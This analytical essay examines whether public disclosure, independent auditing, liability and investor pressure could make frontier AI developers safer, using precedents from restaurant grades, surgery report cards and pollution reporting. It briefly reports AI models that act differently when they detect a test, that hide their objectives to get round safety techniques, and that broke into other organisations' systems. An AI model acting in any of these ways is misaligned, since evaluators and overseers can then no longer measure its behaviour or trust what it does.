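The Gujarat experiment is also better evidence for independent auditing than for market discipline. The plants' readings went to a regulator that could close them down, so the result did not depend on customers caring about pollution. An AI developer whose true figures reached only its customers might change its behaviour less. Inspectors in Gujarat could also measure the same chimney again, whereas a model that detects a test may behave differently with customers than with the auditor or anyone who repeats the audit.

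Under a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign auditors and pay them from it. Few organisations can do this work, and some of the companies' demands could reduce the number further. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, reports that the measures under discussion included barring evaluators placed inside one developer from working at another at the same time.

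Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and falling house prices explain some of this failure, but agencies also risked losing issuers to more generous competitors, and a small number of banks brought in much of their work. Auditors of frontier AI developers would also depend on a small number of customers.

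METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But developers give it access to models and free computing credits, which it uses for both research and evaluations. A developer could therefore punish METR by ending its cooperation.

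### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators will see much of that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

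Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see this team's work.

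METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms apply only to the evaluators that Anthropic trusts most. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish.

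Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, METR's access resembles AAL-2 in most respects and exceeds it in some, but falls short of AAL-3, under which auditors could examine anything.

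OpenAI has promised evaluators "editorial independence", but it had published fewer details by mid-October. It told Reuters that it does not seek the right to approve the full text of a report. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. OpenAI also wants both sides to agree on scope and access before testing begins. This is reasonable for planning, but it could prevent evaluators from investigating a problem they discover partway through.

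The Indian Express cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Reuters saw an existing contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers test results, the developer could block their publication.

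The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. An opinion column in Financial Express goes further and suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what the public version should leave out. This would help with the hardest cases, in which a fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. The company would no longer decide what to withhold, but the reviewer could still keep the trade secret out of the public version.

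On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The findings were awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

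Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR acknowledges the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

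McCandlish also said that this project began well before the October arrangement and was separate from it, so the study isn't a test of the new publication terms. It does suggest what readers can expect from heavily redacted work. The redacted study still gave the headline figure, its range and the name of the organisation that produced it, which is about as much as the front page of an AI card would contain. It gave too little about methods to fill in most of the card's second layer.

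### The legal penalty for a false figure

An evaluator can expose a false figure but cannot make a company correct it. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems evaluators find. Supporters of disclosure would leave it mostly to customers to press companies for such fixes, but nearly all rely on the law to punish lies.

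The main federal law is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text. A false figure on an AI card would give the FTC a similar case.

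Workado had to stop making claims it couldn't support, but it did not pay a fine. This is common, because the FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim. It can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks the FTC's order. A frontier developer might therefore face little more than legal fees and bad publicity for its first false figure.

State consumer laws often allow penalties immediately. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They accuse the company of promoting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026), and allege that it knowingly misled the public (Field, *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*, 2026).

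The states also argue that ChatGPT is a public nuisance because it endangers residents' health, for instance by reinforcing delusions and encouraging self-harm. This argument does not depend on what OpenAI said, so an honest card would be little defence against it. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want damages, penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

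Florida sued OpenAI in June, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* describes a separate case under Texas's deceptive trade practices law. The allegations remain unproven. OpenAI says it has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving them.

These cases show why a card might make deception easier to prove. The states have to establish what parents understood by "safe", and a company can answer that such words are ordinary sales talk. Standard & Poor's made a similar argument when the US government sued it over its mortgage ratings, saying its promises of objectivity were too vague for investors to rely on. The judge disagreed, and the company eventually paid $1.375 billion to settle. A developer would struggle to call "0 unauthorised actions in 3,000 tasks" vague, and an auditor could check the claim against the test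 logs.

Investors can also sue. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, they generally have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and that they lost money as a result. A false safety figure could support such a suit if, for example, a developer used it to hide the theft of its model weights and its shares fell when the theft became public.

### Whether liability teaches silence

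All these laws punish statements more readily than silence, which may encourage companies to say less. The case against OpenAI depends partly on the company's promotion of ChatGPT as safe. A competitor's lawyer might advise against making any safety claims or publishing any figures that a later test could contradict. Securities law creates a similar incentive. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the securities rule against misleading statements. An omission counts only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

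A voluntary card is particularly exposed to this problem. A developer that fills in all ten rows gives its opponents ten claims to attack, and it can avoid this by publishing nothing. The legal risk therefore discourages disclosure, just as the $15 cost of a card does.

Supporters of required disclosure can reply that a mandatory format stops developers from saying less, because they all have to fill in the same rows and a blank is itself a violation. But the format works only if the law penalizes blanks. The investors in *Macquarie* couldn't sue over silence alone, even though they claimed that SEC rules had required the missing disclosure. The SEC could still enforce its own rules. The FRONTIER Act would penalize omissions with daily fines in the reports it covers.

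Companies could still disclose less elsewhere if a card were mandatory. System cards contain much that a ten-row card would not require, including failures that developers found and described voluntarily. If lawyers started to treat every extra page as a risk, buyers might get ten reliable figures but lose much of the context needed to interpret them. Companies could also weaken the promises in their safety frameworks, since a vague commitment is harder to break. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of losing context by protecting explanations that a company gives in good faith, as the FRONTIER Act does for its required reports. Weak promises are harder to deal with, because a company that makes a weak promise and keeps it has not made a false statement.

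## Whether customers act on safety information

An accurate, audited card has no effect if customers ignore it. Mary Graham, whose essay warned against expecting quick results from AI transparency, has studied this problem with Archon Fung and David Weil in fields from food labels to campaign finance. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe the necessary steps as an "action cycle". A firm publishes a fact, and customers notice it, understand it and change what they buy. The firm then notices that change, works out the reason and improves its product.

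Disclosure works only if the information fits the existing routines of customers and managers. Customers need comparable information when and where they choose a product, and managers need to see how customers respond to it. A restaurant owner who gets a bad grade can check the week's sales, but a developer that loses 2% of its customers in a quarter may not know whether they left because of its safety figures or its prices.

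Customers can also act on information in ways that supporters of disclosure didn't intend. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of nutrition labels, which were supposed to reduce heart disease and cancer. Many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they used the labels to cut calories and often kept eating too much saturated fat. Similarly, a customer tired of refusals might use an AI card's row on wrongful refusals to find the most permissive model.

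Disclosure of hospital errors shows how the cycle can fail at the start. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Several states made hospitals disclose errors, but Fung and colleagues judged these systems ineffective by 2004, partly because it takes an expert to tell an error from bad luck, and few people are present when an error happens. Most patients also ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctors and families instead.

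### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

The most famous success of safety disclosure is Los Angeles County's letter grades for restaurants, which are displayed in their windows. County inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but diners had not seen the results. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. From January 1998 inspectors gave a grade card to every restaurant they visited, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants display it.

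Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection scores, tax records for 13,544 restaurants and hospital admissions. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. With the cards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. More generous inspectors could have explained that increase, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that the cards had reduced them by 20%.

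Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited that health finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Ho and colleagues had also relied on the finding when they designed a trial of grading in Seattle. They then collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used data for 1995 to 1999.

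The longer record includes one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks, which hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced grades. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

They also object that the statistical model did not let foodborne illness outside Los Angeles follow its own trend. When they correct this and compare Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, a fall of about 24% becomes a rise of about 2%. When they compare it with the rest of the state, a fall of about 18% remains, but it shrinks to a level that chance could explain once they include campylobacter, one of the two main causes of foodborne illness.

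In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion. Admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but it could not explain a decline that began years before the grades were introduced.

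Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still decent evidence that diners used the grades and some evidence that restaurants responded. The evidence that fewer people fell ill is now weak. The scores should also be treated with some caution. The Transparency Policy Project, set up by Fung, Graham and Weil, acknowledges research that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies among inspectors in New York.

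### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that are missing from the states' data. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 2% chance of dying and 20 who look the same on paper but have a 10% chance. The expected death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away those 20, it falls to 2% without any improvement in the surgery.

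Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether surgeons did this. They used records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. They also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, because hospitals can rarely turn away an emergency.

After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than before, relative to those in other states, but heart-attack patients were not. Illness was measured by how much hospital care patients had needed in the previous year. More of the heart-attack patients had bypass surgery, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones. In a separate survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

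Among sicker heart-attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among these patients, while another found no significant change. Average hospital spending per heart-attack patient rose by about 4%. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

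The information did some good. Sicker patients became more likely to end up in teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a rough sign of quality. But most of the earlier New York studies, which had reported dramatic improvements in care, looked only at people who had the surgery. Death rates among those people would fall even if the only change was that surgeons avoided the sickest patients.

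AI developers could do much the same. A developer could reduce harmful answers about suicide by making its chatbot end every conversation on the subject. The published figure would improve, but users in distress would get no help. The row on wrongful refusals would show this only if the test included such conversations. A developer could also reduce its count of serious incidents by not selling to hospitals and banks.

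### Whether disclosure generally fails

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) think the problem goes far beyond surgery. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they found several hundred statutes in California, Illinois and Michigan that require disclosures from lenders, dog breeders, pawnshops and others. They then surveyed research on whether such disclosures help people decide, and concluded that they generally don't.

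Their explanation resembles the action cycle but includes more ways for disclosure to fail. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts. Firms have to gather those facts and present them clearly, often against their own interests. People then have to read the result, understand it and use it, usually for a decision they have never faced, such as choosing a cancer treatment. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

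One harm of disclosure, they argue, is that it drives out better regulation. Lawmakers who have required an AI card can say that they have dealt with the problem, even if nobody reads the card. A supporter who wants the card in place of binding rules is therefore taking a larger risk than one who wants both.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. Supporters also point out that much of the evidence that disclosure fails comes from long documents such as loan agreements and consent forms, whereas a diner can read a restaurant's letter grade in a second. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called the Los Angeles restaurant grades an "emblem of simplification", according to Ho and colleagues.

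An experiment in San Francisco supports this reply without relying on the disputed hospital figures. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. Yelp then added an alert that appeared only for the worst restaurants, using the same threshold, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. Purchase intentions are not the same as sales, but the alert changed them even though it gave diners almost no new information. On an AI card, a warning beside any row below a stated minimum would probably affect customers more than reporting the figures to another decimal place.

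Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the Los Angeles study, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a report card for health insurers might not work as well as restaurant grades, because some customers want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care at any price. Insurers might also try to raise their grades even where the criteria were poor. A single letter could serve all diners because almost everyone wants a clean kitchen, but AI customers disagree much more about what they want from a model.

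### Four conditions, applied to AI

Customers are more likely to make a firm safer when they bear the harm themselves, can take in the result at a glance and can switch cheaply, and when the firm cannot easily improve its figure without improving its product. AI products do unevenly on all four:

| Condition | Restaurant grades | Surgery report cards | AI for consumers | AI for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
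| Buyer bears the harm | Yes | Yes | For errors and loss of privacy | For damage to the company |
| Result is simple to use | Letter in the window | Adjusted death rates | A grade could be, ten rows less so | Staff can study a full card |
| Switching is cheap | Yes | Limited by distance and insurance | Usually | Often not |
| Measure is hard to game | Partly | No | No | Better if the company runs its own tests |

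Consumers usually have alternatives. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 98.9% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 95.8% of Google's Gemini, while between 77% and 79% had heard of each of Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Respondents' main choice of assistant was much more concentrated, with Meta AI, DeepSeek and Perplexity each chosen by about 1% or less. So people can know about an alternative for a long time without switching to it. A user can install another chatbot in a minute but may not want to lose old conversations, and an employee often has to use whatever the employer has bought.

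Companies can evaluate safety information better than consumers can. A bank can pay someone to study the card and test the model on the bank's own work. Developers cannot prepare for such tests as easily as for a public benchmark. But a bank that has built software around one model has to rewrite and retest that software before switching to another. The bank has the most influence before it signs the contract, so a card that is published late or changes every month would be less useful.

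The main weakness of public disclosure is that both restaurants and AI developers can game the measures. A restaurant's staff must act to game an inspection, for example by cleaning up just before the inspector arrives. But some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody at the developer intended it.

### What AI customers say and do

Researchers have started to ask AI users what they would choose. In an experiment reported in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical AI plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The tasks came from the respondent's own life, which let the researchers test whether people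 cared more when the subject was sensitive. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses a similar method to compare how much people in different cultures value different ethical principles.

These experiments are a good way to learn what people would give up for privacy, but they can't show whether people would use an AI card. The researchers put the facts directly in front of respondents, who therefore didn't have to find them, the step where most disclosures fail. Respondents also didn't have to pay for the plan they chose. Neither experiment offered a model that was harder to misuse or less likely to exceed its permissions, so neither measured willingness to pay for the kind of safety that most of the card would report.

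The clearest movement of real customers came in February 2026. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* reports that Anthropic had refused Pentagon terms that lacked safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the contract's value at up to $200 million.

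Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app 295% more often on the Saturday than on the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). The typical daily change over the previous month had been 9% (Invezz, 2026, *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash*). Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13%, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. By Monday, Claude was the most downloaded app on American phones (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

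A rise of 295% means about four times as many uninstalls as the day before, which may still be a small share of users. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes the app each day, four in 10,000 did so that Saturday. Some of those people will have kept their accounts and used the website, and others will have come back. The figures cover only a few days, so they can't show whether OpenAI lost many customers for good.

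The episode still gives supporters of disclosure some encouragement, because it shows that customers sometimes punish a company for harm to other people. Many users left over surveillance and weapons, which were unlikely to affect their own use of a chatbot. But the conditions were close to ideal, since the story was simple and widely reported, and users could download a free chatbot from a competitor that had just refused the same terms. They were also reacting to a contract, not to a change in a published safety measure. A card that showed a developer's resistance to misuse falling from six hours to four would be unlikely to cause the same reaction.

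The Pentagon, by contrast, wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic would accept, and it took its business to a competitor. A developer would have to lose about 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month for a whole year to lose $200 million in revenue. Many of the people who deleted ChatGPT presumably paid nothing for it. Large buyers can use their bargaining power to demand more safety, as NASA did with its contractors, or to demand less.

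One dispute with an army is weak evidence of how a hospital or an insurance company chooses a model. Their tenders would be better evidence. If buyers regularly asked for jailbreak times or incident counts, and bidders lost contracts because of bad answers, the market argument would have much firmer support than a weekend of app downloads gives it. Without such evidence, it is only a plausible guess that professional buyers will use the card.

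### Harms that customers notice and harms they don't

Customers are most likely to act on ordinary errors. A lawyer whose AI assistant invents court cases will find out quickly and has a strong reason to switch. A card would help such customers avoid a bad product before it harmed them, and they could then judge from experience whether the card was right.

Privacy is harder for customers to judge, because a user may never learn that someone read or leaked a conversation. A card could therefore tell customers something they could not find out for themselves. The privacy experiment at least concerns facts that a company knows and can state plainly, such as whether it trains on conversations.

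Consumer pressure may work best for preventing harm to children. According to ProMarket's article on film-style ratings, developers that take part will earn more because parents will look for reliable products. The article cites no sales figures, but the prediction is reasonable because parents care intensely about child safety and a "child-safe" label is as easy to read as a letter grade. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Camille François, J. Nathan Matias and their coauthors want model cards to improve transparency about child safety. However, the parent who reads the label often doesn't choose the chatbot, since a teenager can install a different one without asking.

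A diner can avoid food poisoning by walking out of a restaurant with a C, but a customer acting alone can't escape a catastrophic risk by leaving a product. Someone who cancels a subscription because the model could help build a biological weapon is in as much danger as before, unless enough other customers leave to change what the developer does. Disasters are also too rare for customers to learn from experience whether the card was right. Some people would leave anyway on principle, as some ChatGPT users did in February, but most would have to give up a product that works well for them to get a reduction in risk too small to notice.

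## Whether investors act on safety information

Shareholders have a more direct reason than customers to worry about a disaster, because they own part of the company that a court might order to pay for the damage. If they learn that the company is riskier than they thought, they can sell their shares purely to protect their own money.

### How a safety figure could move a share price

A share is a claim on future profits. Its price depends on how large investors expect those profits to be and on the annual return they demand, which companies call their cost of capital. For a company with steady profits the relation is simple:

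V = π / r

If investors expect a company to earn a constant annual profit, its value is that profit divided by the return they require. A developer expected to earn $10 billion a year is worth $100 billion if investors require a 10% return. Suppose its AI card then reveals weak protection of its model weights. If investors expect thefts and lawsuits to cost an average of $1 billion a year, the company's value falls to $90 billion. If they instead keep their profit forecast but require an 11% return, it falls to about $91 billion.

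Managers mind a lower valuation partly because they own shares and partly because it makes raising money more expensive. A developer worth $100 billion that sells $10 billion of new shares gives the buyers 9.1% of the company, while one worth $90 billion has to give them 10%. The difference matters more to frontier developers than to a company that funds itself from profits, because they raise money so often.

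Investors count only what the company will lose. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year. Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so their expected loss is at most $100 million a year, or 2% of the expected damage. Even a share price that reflected this loss perfectly would give the developer far too little reason to prevent the disaster.

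A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies has a broader interest in safety, since an AI disaster would damage the rest of its portfolio too. It might press the developer to be careful, although it would pay for the campaign while every other fund shared the benefit. Selling gives no protection to an investor who fears that AI might cause human extinction, because whatever they bought instead would also become worthless.

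### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best precedent for this kind of pressure comes from pollution. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US Congress required factories to report, but not limit, how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures in June 1989, in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

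James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) examined what happened to the share prices of the companies in the inventory. He looked for abnormal returns, which are the part of a price change that the wider market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share usually moves one and a half times as much as the market and the market falls by 2%, the share's expected return is −3%. If the share falls by 5%, its abnormal return is −2%. Hamilton found statistically significant negative abnormal returns when the figures came out, with an average loss of $4.1 million per company on the first day. Newspapers were also more likely to write about companies with higher emissions.

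That is a small loss for most publicly traded companies, but some lost much more than the average. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell the most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

Investors reacted to a published figure, and the companies whose share prices fell most then seemed to improve. The price falls may not have been the cause, though. The same companies were also under pressure from journalists, angry neighbours and regulators, who could all read the inventory. A company that releases a lot of waste may also have more low-cost ways to reduce it.

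Pollution may also have fallen less than the reports suggest. Total reported releases dropped by nearly half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s, but factories estimated many of the figures themselves. They had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount, so a factory whose use fell from just above the threshold to just below it appeared to have cut its releases to nothing. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitors in 2006 and found that the monitors did not always record the large reductions that factories reported.

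A 1998 study of chemical companies by Madhu Khanna, Wilma Rose Quimio and Dora Bojilova is perhaps the most worrying for supporters of an AI card. Companies whose shares fell after later disclosures of the data released less waste on site but sent more of it elsewhere, and the effect on their total waste was negligible.

AI developers could respond in similar ways, such as by moving risky work to a contractor or defining incidents more narrowly. Investors in 1989 could also compare pounds of a given chemical, which are the same at every factory, and it is hard to find an equally comparable measure for AI. The inventory is good evidence that investors notice a surprising figure in a common unit, but weaker evidence that their attention reduces harm.

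### Using the filings that already exist

Investors already read the reports that public companies file with the SEC, so these are an obvious place for safety information. A company files a Form 10-K every year and a Form 8-K soon after certain important events. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025.

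An investor who wanted to know about safety would have learned little from the filings. Almost all of them concerned business matters, such as licensing a model or buying computing capacity, and safety rarely came up. A small language model used to sort them rated about two-thirds as positive in tone. The largest technology companies filed very little, with 14 filings from Amazon and 12 from Meta in nearly three years. The scarcity of safety information doesn't prove that companies were hiding problems, since a healthy business has more contracts than serious problems to report. Most of the 1,741 companies presumably use AI rather than develop frontier models.

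Strauss and colleagues want to copy a rule that the SEC adopted for cybersecurity in 2023. A company that decides it has suffered an important cyber incident must report it on a Form 8-K within four business days. Companies must also describe every year how they manage cyber risk. Strauss and colleagues think companies now report incidents faster and in a more comparable way, and appear to devote more resources to cybersecurity.

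Their AI version would add an item to the 8-K for AI incidents, such as a model failure that misprices loans or a sudden loss of access to a supplier's model. The annual report would explain how a company tests and monitors its systems, who is accountable for them and which suppliers it depends on. Standard machine-readable tags would make companies easier to compare.

They suggest that a company should consider filing a report when its rate of harmful outputs or jailbreaks differs significantly from its past rate. These rates resemble the AI card's row on resistance to misuse. However, each company would compare its figures with its own history and publish a change only if it judged the change material.

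### What materiality leaves out

US courts weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude to decide whether it is material, meaning important enough to investors. Strauss and colleagues prefer this test to technical thresholds such as a model's computing power, because investors, courts and company boards already understand it.

The materiality test works well for a failure that costs a company money next month, but it may miss a very unlikely catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would destroy it. Its expected annual loss is $150 million, or 0.01% of its value, which management could plausibly call immaterial. That judgment would be the same if the disaster also did $10 trillion of damage to other people.

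At a 1 in 100 chance, the expected loss is $15 billion, which would be hard to leave out. The result therefore depends heavily on a probability that management must estimate without any record of similar disasters. Courts don't apply the test as a simple formula, and a cautious lawyer might disclose even the smaller risk, but a one-sentence warning could do that without any safety test results. The State of AI, a newsletter, points out that the rules assume the worst outcome is financial.

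Strauss and O'Reilly accept this limit. They argue that corporate filings should cover the risks that come from competing for profit, not stories of a runaway superintelligence. Their position is coherent, but half the purpose of a card for frontier developers is to report on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Their proposal would add useful information about ordinary failures, and someone else would have to require reporting on those other risks.

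### What the SEC and Congress have done

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a more modest proposal on 4 December 2025, recommending that companies define what they mean by AI, say whether their board oversees it, and report its material effects on internal operations and customers. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, the committee cited figures for the large US companies in the S&P 500. While 60% viewed AI as a material risk, only 40% provided AI-related disclosures and 15% disclosed information about board oversight.

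These figures are slightly puzzling, because companies normally show that they consider a risk material by disclosing it. The figures probably use different definitions of a disclosure, which tends to support the committee's complaint that the information is inconsistent. None of the committee's recommendations would require a safety test.

The SEC showed little interest in new AI disclosure rules. Its chair, Paul Atkins, urged it not to write prescriptive disclosure requirements for every "new thing", and another commissioner, Hester Peirce, questioned whether it should impose uniform requirements on companies when industries adopt AI in different ways. Her objection is reasonable for airlines and banks, which use AI for different purposes, but weaker for a handful of frontier developers that sell similar models to the same customers.

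The SEC has since paid more attention to whether existing statements are true. On 30 October 2026, its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said it would act where AI disclosures fall short, according to The National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus*. He spoke in a week when technology shares had lost more than $1 trillion and investors' main worry was whether AI spending would pay off. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove's article *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) explains that companies may take enormous financial risks as long as they do not mislead investors about them.

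Two Democratic and two Republican senators who share this financial worry introduced the AUDIT AI Act on 19 November 2026. It would direct the SEC to write rules on disclosing how companies oversee AI, how they finance it and what risks it brings. The deadline would be 180 days, according to Faisal's *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (2026). Public companies outside finance would have to identify the joint ventures, leases and guarantees behind their data centres, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). The SEC could conceivably use the part on risks to require safety figures, but the sponsors' stated concern is debt. Their bill would do more to help investors judge whether a developer can pay its bills than whether its models are dangerous.

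### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's stock market listing gave investors a long list of AI risks to consider. The company submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the SEC in June and published it on 26 October. Between those dates, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both paused some of their work. Journalists wondered how the lawyers would write about AI risk, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried drafting the warning.

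Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO prospectus to risk factors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts that section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's equivalent. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take nearly five hours.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment. It warns that an AI catastrophe might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover, which undermines the hope that insurers will price the worst risks and pass the cost back to developers.

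The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are candid, but an investor cannot use them to tell whether Anthropic protects its model weights better than OpenAI does. Anthropic describes safety incidents largely in terms of harm to its own business, as a prospectus is supposed to do. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If that is right, Anthropic's shareholders have a reason to care about OpenAI's safety. But market discipline would also be weaker, because other developers would share the consequences of an incident however careful they had been.

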